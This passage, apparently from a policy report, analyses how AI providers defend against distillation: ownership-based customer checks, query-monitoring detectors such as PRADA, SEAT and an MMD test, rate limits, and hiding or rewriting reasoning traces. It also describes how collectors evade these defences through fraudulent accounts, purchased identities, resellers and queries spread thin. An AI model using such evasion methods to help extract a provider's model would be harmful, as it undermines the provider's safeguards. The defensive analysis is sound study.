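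Lists of names also miss subsidiaries. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore barred organisations whose owners control them from a region where it does not sell, wherever the organisations operate. These include any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions (Anthropic, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Its reasons included distillation and the risk that governments could compel such companies to share data or help their intelligence services. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the list of supported regions part of the customer's contract, so buying in violation of the list is a breach of contract.

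A provider needs a method for determining indirect ownership. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Germany. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the German firm, which is below the threshold. But a test that follows control from one company to the next would bar the German firm, because each company in the chain controls the one below it. Anthropic's wording about control suggests the second method. A provider should publish which method it uses, because otherwise a customer with an ordinary group structure can't tell whether it is eligible.

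### Location or ownership

OpenAI and Google screen customers mainly by location. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that both companies had confirmed supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, all three of which are on the 1260H list. In *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, Constantin (2026) stressed that the sales were legal. American export controls did not restrict the subsidiaries' access to these services.

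The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compared the providers' rules. Google permits use in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that forbid distillation. OpenAI restricts access in mainland China and Hong Kong, but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its protections. According to The News International, OpenAI told the Financial Times that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access".

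The table applies the two kinds of rule to five customers. Both columns assume that the provider does not sell in China.

| Customer | Rule based on location | Rule based on location and ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore | Accept | Refuse |
| A French company's office in Shanghai | Refuse | Refuse |
| A Singapore start-up with 40% Chinese corporate ownership | Accept | Accept, unless the Chinese owners control it in another way |
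| A Chinese citizen living in New Zealand | Accept | Accept |
| A laboratory in China using another person's account abroad | Accept until discovered | Accept until discovered |

A location rule is easier to enforce than an ownership rule because the provider can quickly check network and billing addresses, although these are unreliable. It is a weak defence against distillation by a multinational company, since an office in a permitted country, such as Singapore, can send the model's answers to headquarters. An ownership rule closes this gap for companies that identify themselves truthfully. However, it also excludes subsidiaries that only want a coding assistant, and a laboratory with no parent company can satisfy it by incorporating in a permitted country under a founder who lives there.

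Alibaba's case gives some support to OpenAI's approach. By July 2026 OpenAI had suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation, which it could do partly because some of Alibaba's subsidiaries were buying under their own names. Anthropic had barred such companies since September 2025. But according to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic later told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. American agencies date Alibaba's alleged collection to late 2025, after the ban. If Anthropic is right, the ban did not keep Alibaba out, and Anthropic had to work out from the traffic who was behind the accounts.

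This doesn't prove that open access is safer. OpenAI acted only after it suspected collection, and it has not published how much the affiliated users had already gathered. A company can also buy openly through one subsidiary and covertly through other accounts. The sensible compromise is to accept a foreign rival's subsidiary only under its own name, for a stated use, and with a cap on the whole corporate group's volume.

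Enforcement of the ownership rule has also been patchy. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that Chinese firms allegedly kept reaching Claude through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services. Anthropic responded that it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules.

### Checking again, and offering less

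A company can change owners, and a customer can sell a verified account. A provider therefore has to repeat the check, either at fixed intervals or when an account's behaviour changes, such as when its volume jumps, its usual country changes or its traffic starts to look like that of many unrelated people. Fixed intervals treat all customers alike, but most of the customers they inconvenience have not changed. Checking after a change in behaviour finds more problems per customer questioned, but it depends on how well the provider monitors accounts.

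Anthropic now rechecks some customers. Its policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 makes access depend on both location and company ownership, and use from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale can lead to an identity check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. One user reported passing a review on 31 October and losing the account after a second review on 12 November. Some users said they lost access after showing Chinese passports, while others kept it. Russian passport holders living abroad have also reported suspensions, though Anthropic has not confirmed nationality as the cause, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). These are individual users' accounts, and Anthropic has released no totals, but they suggest that customers cannot predict the result of a check from the published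 rule.

When a customer fails an identity check, the provider can close the account or offer a lower tier of service. Closing the account immediately stops anyone from collecting outputs through it, but doing so by mistake interrupts an honest customer's work. OpenAI lets customers it does not approve keep the access they already have. This fallback matters more because OpenAI says its staff cannot manually override a result, and some customers will fail because of problems such as a damaged passport. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a help form to people who still cannot verify and an appeal form to those whose accounts it has closed.

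A workable set of tiers might look like this.

| Tier | What the customer can use | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Older models, low limits | Email address and payment method |
| Standard | Current models, ordinary volume | One person's identity document or a company registration |
| High volume | The newest models, long agent sessions, bulk requests | Company registration, beneficial owners, stated purpose, a named contact |
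| Resale | Any of the above for other people | All the high-volume evidence, plus the reseller's own checks on its customers |

The basic tier has to contain only outputs that the provider can afford to lose, because collectors will use it.

### How checks fail

A check fails when the person who passes it is not the person who uses the account. A collector may borrow or buy an identity, go through a reseller, or set up a front company with genuine papers. Cheng reported in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* that people in Indonesia completed identity checks on strangers' accounts for a few dollars or less. At an assumed $5 per identity, 24,000 verified accounts would cost a collector $120,000. A well-funded laboratory could pay that, but it might deter an individual reseller with thin margins.

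Providers can spot failed identity checks later if supposedly separate customers share a payment method, start work within seconds of one another or verify from the same device. Another sign is a new account replacing a banned one, as Anthropic found when it banned accounts in a proxy network.

A provider can also measure whether its check works by comparing the share of all accounts that passed it with the share of later-banned accounts that had passed it. If the two shares are close, verified accounts are about as likely as others to be banned, and the check filters out very little. The comparison has to cover accounts of similar age and volume, because a provider that verifies only its heaviest users will find more misuse among them.

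Anthropic's financial disclosures give a rough idea of how much it sells to rule-breaking customers before catching them. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* (roughly, "A short history of Claude account bans") reports that, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found had broken its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. Anthropic explained that it takes time to find and block violators and that it keeps receiving their payments until then, according to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (roughly, "Anthropic may have earned up to $2.3 billion from violators of Claude's access rules").

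Collectors may not account for most of this money, since the breaches include resale and use from unsupported countries by people who just wanted the product. The figure also excludes breaches that Anthropic never found. Such revenue gives providers an incentive to screen customers slowly, because they earn more in the meantime.

### Turning the check into a legal duty

So far each company decides for itself whom to check. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making KYC compulsory in a related business, cloud computing, in which companies rent out processors and storage. The proposal was based on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers, launching attacks from them and disappearing before investigators could identify them. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a concern about foreign customers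 who train powerful models on rented American processors.

The proposal would have required cloud companies to work out which customers were foreign and verify those customers' identities. The companies would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would also have identified each foreign company's beneficial owners, which the proposal defined as individuals who hold at least 25% of a company or exercise substantial control over it. Foreign resellers would have had to run the same kind of checks. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained certain large models that could help with cyberattacks.

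The department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, removing the main basis for the reports on model training, but his own 2021 order still allowed for the identity checks. In the summer of 2026 the Atlantic Council described American policy on access to leading models as a "company-first approach", in which each provider decides which customers to accept.

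Even if the proposed rule had been finalized, it probably would not have covered the sale of a model's answers. It applied to services on which customers can run software of their choice, and someone who sends prompts to Claude is not running their own software on Anthropic's servers. A customer-check requirement aimed at distillation would need to cover model access explicitly.

A duty to check customers would also have to cover sales made through other companies, as well as the model makers' direct sales. In 2025 Anthropic made 47% of its sales, about $2.16 billion, through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, which collected the customers' payments, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

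The natural solution is to make each company check the customers it signs contracts with. Model providers and cloud platforms would check their direct customers, and a reseller would check its own customers and prove to its supplier that it had done so. The Atlantic Council recommends a similar approach that includes disclosing the beneficial owners of every AI reseller and business customer in the chain. It bases its argument on the spyware trade, where vendors set up subsidiaries in new countries whenever one country tightened its rules.

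A cloud platform might object to handing over its customer list to a competitor. Amazon and Google, for example, both sell Anthropic's models and compete with it. The platform could instead label each customer's requests with a fixed code and withhold the customer's name. The provider could then spot a suspicious pattern and ask the platform to investigate. Resellers who already hide their customers would ignore the duty or lie, but a provider could close an unregistered reseller's accounts without having to prove distillation.

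### What banking shows

Banks have had to follow KYC rules for decades, and critics think the rules have achieved little. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes broad KYC duties for AI, says that in a single year complying with the American rules cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports on customers, which led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency. That is about $215 million and 102,000 reports per investigation.

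Those ratios make the system look worse than it probably is. The FBI and other agencies use the reports too, and the IRS count leaves out crimes that the checks deterred. A model provider can also benefit without a prosecution, since it can close an account the same day a check exposes the customer as a rival.

The evidence on reporting thresholds is more useful. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people who want to avoid a report split their deposits into smaller sums. Congress made this a crime, but the Cato Institute argues that the AI equivalent, spreading work over many accounts and providers, is cheaper and harder to detect. The accounts in Anthropic's February accusation had low average use, which is consistent with that argument.

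Unnecessary reports are also hard to get rid of. In 1994 Congress told the Treasury to cut cash transaction reports by at least 30%, and in 2001 it found that their volume was again interfering with law enforcement. A law that punished AI providers for missing a collector but not for reporting an innocent customer would encourage the same overreporting. The Cato Institute does accept KYC where a laboratory gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. Such a provider has few customers to check and a strong reason to know each of them.

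### What the checks would cost

The provider's yearly cost of checking customers is roughly *F* + *N*(*c* + *mhw*). *F* is the fixed cost of software, legal advice and permanent staff, *N* is the number of customers checked, and *c* is the fee an outside company charges per check. Manual review adds an average of *mhw* per customer, where *m* is the share of customers who need it, *h* is the hours each review takes and *w* is the reviewer's hourly cost.

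The table compares a small model developer with a large provider. The figure of 300,000 business customers is Anthropic's from September 2025, as reported in CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. Everything else in the table is an assumption.

| | Small developer | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers checked in a year | 2,000 | 300,000 |
| Fixed cost | $100,000 | $5 million |
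| Outside checks at $20 each | $40,000 | $6 million |
| Manual review of 10%, two hours each at $60 an hour | $24,000 | $3.6 million |
| Total | $164,000 | $14.6 million |
| Cost per customer | $82 | $49 |

For the large provider this is a minor expense, about 0.3% of the nearly $4.6 billion in revenue that Reuters reported for Anthropic in 2025. A small developer with $2 million in revenue would spend about 8% of it. A law that imposed the same duty on both would therefore favour the larger company, unless it exempted developers whose models no rival would want to copy.

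Lost sales could cost the large provider much more than the checks. If the checks had driven away customers worth 2% of revenue, Anthropic would have lost about $92 million in 2025. Anthropic also loses money by refusing customers because of who owns them. CNA reported that an Anthropic executive put the effect of this ownership rule in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". The checks also take up honest customers' time. If each of the 300,000 businesses spent one hour on the forms, at $60 an hour, their combined cost would be $18 million, more than the provider would spend on the checks.

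These costs favour checking fewer customers more thoroughly. Suppose only 5% of the 300,000 customers want high-volume access to the newest models. The provider could spend $200 on each of those 15,000, enough to have someone trace the owners and speak to a named contact, for a total of $3 million plus the fixed cost. A collector could still spread its work over thousands of standard accounts, so the provider would have to watch for accounts that act together.

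## Watching queries for signs of collection

Query monitoring means analyzing prompts, accounts and traffic for patterns typical of collection. A provider needs it to learn what an account is for, because identity checks only show who opened it. A single prompt rarely reveals collection, so the useful evidence comes from many prompts and often from many accounts.

### What to look at first

A provider should begin with the counts its billing system already keeps, because using them costs little and doesn't require anyone to read a prompt. An advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends watching for usage out of proportion to the subscription, new accounts that reach their maximum immediately, and throughput on the scale of a large company. Help Net Security lists further signs from the same advisory, including round-the-clock use with no idle periods and sudden changes in the metadata that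 identifies a customer.

A provider can measure disproportionate use by dividing what an account's usage would have cost through the API by the price of its subscription. If a month's usage on a $200 plan would have cost $6,000 through the API, the ratio is 30. A plan shared by a team of collectors will have a high ratio, but so will the plan of a programmer who leaves a coding agent running every night.

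The next step is to link accounts through shared payment cards, devices, network addresses and timing. This doesn't require reading prompts either, and it shows which accounts to examine together. The links can be hard to find. Anthropic said Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as one operation because it used several types of account.

The provider can then analyse the text. Software can blank out the parts of a prompt that vary, such as names and numbers, and count how often the remaining template recurs. It can also measure how much of the traffic falls within a few subjects and look for requests for the model to spell out its reasoning. Anthropic has built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect such requests. Mathematics teachers also make them, so they are weak evidence of collection unless they arrive in large numbers or from linked accounts.

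Narrow topic coverage is a less reliable sign of collection than it seems. Muennighoff and colleagues spread their thousand training examples over 50 subject areas, and a collector with the same aim may cover subjects more evenly than any real customer. If the provider screens accounts by volume first, low-volume accounts never reach the text analysis, so the provider should add a random sample of them.

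### PRADA and the distances between images

Researchers have tried to replace these rules of thumb with statistical tests. An early one, *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), was designed to protect image classifiers from attackers who had only a few real images and made more by altering them in regular steps. The distances between such images cluster around a few values, while the distances between ordinary customers' images roughly follow a normal distribution.

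For each new image, PRADA finds the distance to the nearest stored image that the model put in the same class. Once it has more than 100 distances it discards the extreme ones and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

W = (Σᵢ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, x̄ is their mean and the aᵢ are constants derived from the normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold that the provider chooses.

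At a threshold of 0.96, PRADA caught two attacks on a model that reads handwritten digits after 120 and 130 queries and another after 5,560, with no false alarms. A model that reads traffic signs was harder to protect. At a threshold of 0.87, PRADA raised no false alarms but missed one of the four attacks. At 0.94 it caught that attack after 440 queries, but it also raised many false alarms on a simulated self-driving car, because the car sent successive photographs of the same sign and these queries were as regular as an attacker's.

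PRADA depends on the attacker's shortage of real data. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to attacks that copy a model's general function, including one that sends images from another public collection. People who collect outputs from language models have no shortage of real questions. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied PRADA's original procedure to text. The procedure raised alarms on 51.6% of innocent users' traffic and 49.0% of attackers', so it could not tell the two apart.

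Juuti and colleagues also estimated that an attacker who knows about the detector would need at least three to ten dummy queries for each useful one to hide the attack. But they acknowledged that an attacker with enough accounts could get around PRADA, because it examines one client at a time.

### SEAT and accounts that repeat themselves

In 2021 Zhanyuan Zhang, Yizheng Chen and David Wagner proposed SEAT, which looks for accounts whose queries are too similar to one another. It uses an encoder, a model that turns each query into a list of numbers so that similar queries get similar lists. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), SEAT trains this encoder adversarially, on inputs altered to fool it. *FDINet* (2023) describes a reconstruction of SEAT that used the protected model itself as the encoder, trained it for 20 more rounds and chose a threshold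 that gave few false alarms.

The statistic is the share of an account's query pairs that are more similar than a cutoff *c*:

r = (number of pairs with similarity above *c*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2),

where *n* is the number of queries. Liu and colleagues built a version for text and set *c* so that about 1% of pairs in ordinary traffic exceed it. A batch of 1,500 ordinary queries has 1,124,250 pairs, so about 11,000 of them would count as similar. A batch with 50,000 similar pairs would look suspicious.

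According to Liu and colleagues, SEAT's inventors tested it on 13 sets of image queries and reported that it flagged fewer than 0.05% of innocent accounts. Attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. The number of extra accounts needed is a practical measure of success, because accounts cost money and no detector makes collection impossible.

On text, SEAT's original procedure caught only 15.0% of collecting users and wrongly flagged 14.3% of innocent ones. One reason for the poor result is that SEAT is designed to detect repetitive queries, but some collectors' questions were evidently more varied than ordinary customers' questions. In the text version, a rule that flagged only unusually repetitive traffic caught 64.3% of the batches made up entirely of collecting queries. A rule that also flagged unusually varied traffic caught all of them, though it still wrongly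 flagged about 13% of innocent batches.

### Comparing a batch of queries with ordinary traffic

Liu and colleagues' own detector asks whether a batch of queries, taken as a whole, differs from normal traffic in either direction. An encoder turns every query into a list of numbers. The detector then compares two batches using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD²(X, Y) = avg k(x, x′) + avg k(y, y′) − 2 avg k(x, y).

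Here X is a batch of ordinary queries from the provider's history, Y is the batch being checked, and k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical queries and close to 0 for very different ones. The first two averages measure similarity within each batch, and the last measures similarity between the batches. If both batches come from the same population, all three averages are about equal, say 0.3, and the result is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. If Y is a set of near-identical competition problems, its internal average might be 0.7 and the average between the batches 0.2, which gives 0.3 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

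To set the alarm threshold, the provider compares 1,000 random pairs of ordinary batches and takes the value that 95% of the results fall below, so it needs no examples of collection. It then compares each new batch with 20 ordinary batches, averages the results, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

Liu and colleagues paired ordinary and collecting queries in fourteen ways. The ordinary queries included medical questions people had asked ChatGPT, film reviews and news items. The collecting queries came from four published extraction methods and included generated medical questions, reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template and text derived from Wikipedia. The detector gave these results on batches of 1,500 queries.

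| Share of the batch from a collector | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The false positive rate was 0.3%, rather than the 5% a 95th-percentile threshold would normally produce, because Liu and colleagues averaged 20 comparisons for each batch. This average varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold, so fewer innocent batches exceed the threshold. With one comparison per batch, the rate was 5.3%.

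The test was also easier than real monitoring. The innocent batches were random samples from the same source as the reference traffic, but no real customer's queries are a random sample of all customers' queries. A law firm that sends only contracts would differ sharply from the average, and the detector would probably flag it. A provider could compare each customer with others in the same trade or with that customer's past traffic, although a newly registered collector would have none.

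The detector also relies on the reference traffic being clean. When Liu and colleagues made collecting queries 10% of the reference, the detector flagged 93.9% of clean batches and none of the batches in which 10% of the queries came from a collector, because that mixture now matched the reference. At 1% contamination, false alarms stayed low, but detection of batches with 5% collecting queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. A provider that has never found its collectors has probably included some of their queries in its reference. Liu and colleagues recommend building the reference from trusted traffic and updating it carefully.

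Liu and colleagues tested collectors who chose more ordinary-looking queries, on a task of judging whether film reviews are positive or negative. In the more successful attempt, detection at the 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, and the student's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the student lost roughly a third of its gain over chance. The researchers warn that a stronger collector might do better.

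### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when collectors are rare. Suppose a provider has one million accounts, of which 1,000 collect. A detector that catches 95% of collectors and wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts gives 950 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, so under 9% of flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

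where *π* is the share of accounts that collect, *t* is the share of collectors caught and *f* is the false positive rate. The table keeps *t* at 95%.

| False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.3% | 950 | 2,997 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |

Lowering the false positive rate matters far more here than catching the last 5% of collectors. Even if the detector caught every collector, only 9.1% of its flags would be right at a false positive rate of 1%.

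Published tests are too small to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.01%. PRADA was tested on about 30 simulated innocent clients. Liu and colleagues scored 2,100 innocent batches, so a 0.3% false-alarm rate would be about six batches. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01%, a provider would have to score about 30,000 independent innocent batches without a false alarm.

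Repeated checks flag more innocent customers. If a provider scores every account once a day and each check has an independent 0.3% chance of a false alarm, 8.6% of innocent accounts, or about 86,000 in a million, will trigger at least one alarm in 30 days. In practice the errors would not be independent, and the same unusual customers would probably trigger alarms repeatedly.

### Judging linked accounts together

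A provider can reduce false alarms by judging groups of linked accounts. Suppose the million accounts form 50,000 groups of 20, and the 1,000 collecting accounts make up 50 of these groups. The provider acts only when the detector flags at least five accounts in a group. If the detector wrongly flags each innocent account independently with a 1% chance, an innocent group has about a 1.4 in a million chance of reaching five. The provider would then expect to wrongly act on 0.07 of the 49,950 innocent groups, compared with 9,990 innocent accounts if it judged accounts individually.

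The same rule catches collectors even with a mediocre detector. If the detector recognises only half of the collecting accounts, a collecting group still has a 99.4% chance of reaching five flags.

This calculation is too optimistic, because false alarms within a group are not independent. Twenty employees of one company use the same software, and if it makes one of them look like a collector, it may do the same to all. In the worst case, every false alarm covers a whole group, and the provider wrongly flags about 500 groups, or 9,990 accounts, as before. The real figure lies between these extremes. A provider can reduce it by flagging a group only when its members differ in ways that an ordinary company's employees would not, such as claiming to be unrelated people in different countries while sharing a payment card.

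Grouping accounts also helps when collectors hide their queries among other traffic. In Liu and colleagues' tests on five of the fourteen pairings, when 10% of the queries in a batch were for collection, the detector flagged only 4.8% of batches of 100 queries but 93.6% of batches of 1,500. If a reseller's accounts each send 100 queries, ten of them for a collector, the provider will almost certainly miss any single account but has a good chance of detecting 15 accounts checked together. Including unrelated accounts by mistake would reduce this benefit. Adding 15 of them would halve the share of collection queries to 5%, and at that share the detector flagged only 74.4% of batches of 1,500.

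### What a rate limit can do

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. The provider doesn't have to decide who is a collector, but the limit does little against anyone with many accounts. Twenty thousand accounts capped at 100 exchanges a day could still make two million a day, and would reach the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation in eight days. Cutting the cap to ten a day would stretch this to 80 days, but it would also block many paying programmers.

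A cap on a linked group of accounts is more useful. If the provider recognised all 20,000 accounts as one operation and limited them to 10,000 exchanges a day in total, the same collection would take 1,600 days. Recognising the operation is harder than enforcing the cap.

Smaller collections escape both caps and detectors. Spread over 20,000 accounts, the roughly 59,000 queries behind the s1 model come to about three per account. According to Lawfare, Google has described a distillation attack of about 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, which would be five per account. PRADA does not begin testing until a client has sent about 100 queries, and three queries are too few for any sensible rule to identify a customer as a collector.

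### From a flag to a suspension

Because many flags are wrong, the response should match the strength of the evidence. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged account belongs to a collector, *B* the benefit of acting if it does, and *C* the harm if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that slowing down a collector saves the provider $100 and slowing down an innocent customer does $5 of harm. The provider should then slow an account when *p* exceeds about 5%. If suspending a collector saves $500 but suspending an innocent business does $2,000 of harm, the provider should suspend an account only when *p* exceeds 80%. At the 1% false positive rate in the example above, a flagged account has *p* = 8.7%, which justifies slowing it but not suspending it. A provider using real figures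 would have to include its customers' losses in *C* as well as its own.

| Evidence | Response | What an innocent customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| One unusual signal | Watch the account more closely | Nothing visible |
| Several signals on one account | Slow it down while staff investigate | Some speed |
| Several signals on linked accounts | Ask for verification and an explanation | Time and personal documents |
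| Strong links and typical collection prompts, confirmed by a person | Suspend the whole group | All service until an appeal succeeds |

Slowing suspicious accounts limits how much they can collect while the provider gathers evidence. Verification works best on groups of accounts, because producing 20 separate people at short notice is harder for a single operator than for a company that employs them.

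Suspending a group's accounts all at once is better than closing them one by one, which lets the operator replace each account and work out which behaviour triggered detection. The American agencies also suggest sending suspected collectors to weaker models or altering their answers without notice. Both measures carry risks when the suspicion is wrong.

### Measuring success

The number of exchanges a collector obtains before the provider stops it is a better measure of monitoring than the number of accounts closed. Closures rise when collectors open more accounts and when the detector wrongly flags more customers. Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. That was early enough to study the campaign, but Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to it in total.

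A provider can check how often its flags are right by giving reviewers a random sample of flagged accounts mixed with unflagged ones, without telling them which is which. The share of suspensions it reverses on appeal also indicates how often it suspends customers wrongly, but this is an underestimate because some innocent customers will leave instead of appealing.

Missed collectors are harder to count. In the million-account example, 50 collectors remain among about 989,000 unflagged accounts, or one in 20,000. Reviewers would have to examine about 60,000 accounts to find three. Staging a collection takes less work. The provider hires a team to gather answers through test accounts, using several patterns and speeds, and records how much the team collects before triggering an alarm. The monitoring staff must not know which accounts are part of the test.

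The price that proxy resellers charge is outside evidence of whether monitoring works. If monitoring makes accounts short-lived and expensive to replace, resold access should cost more than the 10% of the official rate that Qian found. The price could also change for other reasons, such as a provider ending a discount that resellers had exploited, so it is useful only alongside the other measures.

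### What monitoring misses

Some honest customers look like collectors. A company that evaluates AI models sends thousands of test questions in fixed templates, concentrates on reasoning and programming, asks for full working, and switches to a new model on the day it is released. A bank that processes a million documents overnight produces heavy traffic without the timing patterns of human use. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that large business workloads can produce some of the same signals, so volume alone does not prove malicious activity.

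Providers can let evaluation firms and heavy business users declare their plans in advance and then check the traffic against the declaration. This would spare most of them a suspension, but it would not stop a registered evaluator from selling the answers. The same prompt log can be a test record or a training set, depending on what the customer does with the answers after receiving them. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes PRADA, SEAT and the MMD detector, notes that such detectors observe neither the returned answers nor the student model's training.

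If a provider closes a proxy reseller's mixed network, like the one Anthropic described, it also cuts off the students and programmers who bought access through the reseller. The closure does not prove that any particular laboratory was collecting outputs.

These links can disappear when traffic arrives through another company. The American agencies say some aggregators automatically obscure their users' metadata. The model provider may then see one large customer with very mixed traffic, and only the aggregator can separate the accounts behind it. Firms can fill some of these gaps by sharing warning signs, provided each keeps and examines its own records.

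Query monitoring cannot detect a laboratory that trains on purchased logs, because the queries in them came at a normal pace from people with real questions, and the laboratory never sends the provider a request.

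## Changing answers so that they teach less

A provider can also make its answers less useful as training data by releasing less information or changing the text. This may work even when query monitoring misses the collector. The table lists the options from least to most intrusive.

| Option | What the reader loses | What the student model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold token probabilities | A measure of how sure the model was of each word | Information about the words the teacher did not pick |
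| Hide or summarise the reasoning trace | A way to find where an answer went wrong | The method behind the answer |
| Rewrite the trace | A faithful record of the reasoning | Clear steps to imitate |
| Alter the sampling of words | Fluency and some accuracy | Text that improves it in training |
| Give suspected collectors weaker answers | Quality, if the provider suspects the wrong person | Part of the teacher's ability |

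Rewriting and altered sampling are anti-distillation methods, which aim to make outputs worse training data while keeping them useful to readers.

### Withholding probabilities and traces

Hiding token probabilities does not affect most customers, because they only read the text. It does affect developers who use the probabilities as a rough measure of confidence, for example to send doubtful answers to a person for checking. A collector can still estimate the probabilities by repeating a prompt, but this is slow. If the teacher gives a word a 30% chance, measuring that chance at just one position in the text with a standard error of three percentage points takes 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.03² ≈ 233 answers.

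This protection is narrow. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DOGe* that defences designed to stop a student from copying the teacher's probabilities do nothing against one that trains on finished text. The s1 model was trained on finished text, and anyone with an ordinary account can collect such text and train a model the same way.

Providers can withhold more by hiding the model's reasoning trace. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw trace, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A provider that hides traces also has to stop customers from getting the model to reproduce them. The AI company WaveSpeed reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction" for requests that look like attempts to reverse-engineer or distil the model's outputs.

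Replacing full traces with summaries can make failures harder for developers to diagnose. If a coding agent deletes the wrong file, the full trace may show whether the model misread the instruction or misunderstood a tool's output, but a summary can leave out that step. Researchers also lose a source of evidence. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites work on which sentences and tokens in a trace contribute most to the final answer, and nobody outside the provider can do that work on a summary.

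*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) counts this pressure to hide traces among the harms of distillation. Anti-distillation methods would in principle let a provider keep its traces visible, but an altered trace can mislead developers and researchers, whereas a hidden one only leaves them uninformed.

### Rewriting the trace

The simplest way to alter a trace is to have another model rewrite it before the customer sees it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher and the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the rewriter. The rewriter had to keep the final answer correct and the text coherent while making the reasoning harder to learn from.

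They first wrote the rewriting instruction by hand, then had a language model improve it. The improvement worked in a loop:

1. The language model proposes several new instructions, based on earlier ones and their scores.
2. The rewriter applies each instruction to a set of traces.
3. The researchers train small test models, called proxy students, on the rewritten traces. An instruction's score is the average loss of accuracy across these students, compared with the same models trained on the original traces.
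4. The scores go back to the language model, and the loop repeats.

The best instruction reduced the accuracy of students trained on the rewritten traces by up to 61.3%, leaving it below 20% on two mathematics tests, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The students were Llama and Qwen models with one to three billion parameters, and the more capable ones lost more accuracy. Ma and colleagues also tried changing the tokens mathematically to make them harder for a proxy student to learn. That worked less well than a written instruction and needed much more computation.

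The teacher's own accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because, according to Ma and colleagues, the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. The gain therefore comes from pairing a weak teacher with a rewriter about seventeen times its size. A provider defending its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting, so it should not expect the same improvement, and it would still have to pay to generate every trace twice.

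A collector might try to undo the damage by paraphrasing the traces. When Ma and colleagues tested this, the students got even worse, because the paraphrasing program further broke up the structure of the reasoning. But that program was a small, older tool, and a collector could ask a strong language model to repair the reasoning instead of rewording it.

Human readers also get a worse explanation. Ma and colleagues suggest that stronger student models do worse because they learn the "corrupted reasoning patterns" more effectively, and a person learning mathematics from the answers would read the same patterns. Milder rewriting would avoid this, but Ma and colleagues report that an earlier method, which removed the model's self-talk and put conclusions before the steps leading to them, had only a limited effect on student models.

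### Shifting the odds of each word

Antidistillation sampling acts earlier, while the teacher is choosing its words. The provider doesn't know which student a collector will train, so it again uses a proxy student of its own. Ideally it would take every candidate token *v*, train the proxy on it for one step, and measure how much worse the proxy then did on a set of test problems:

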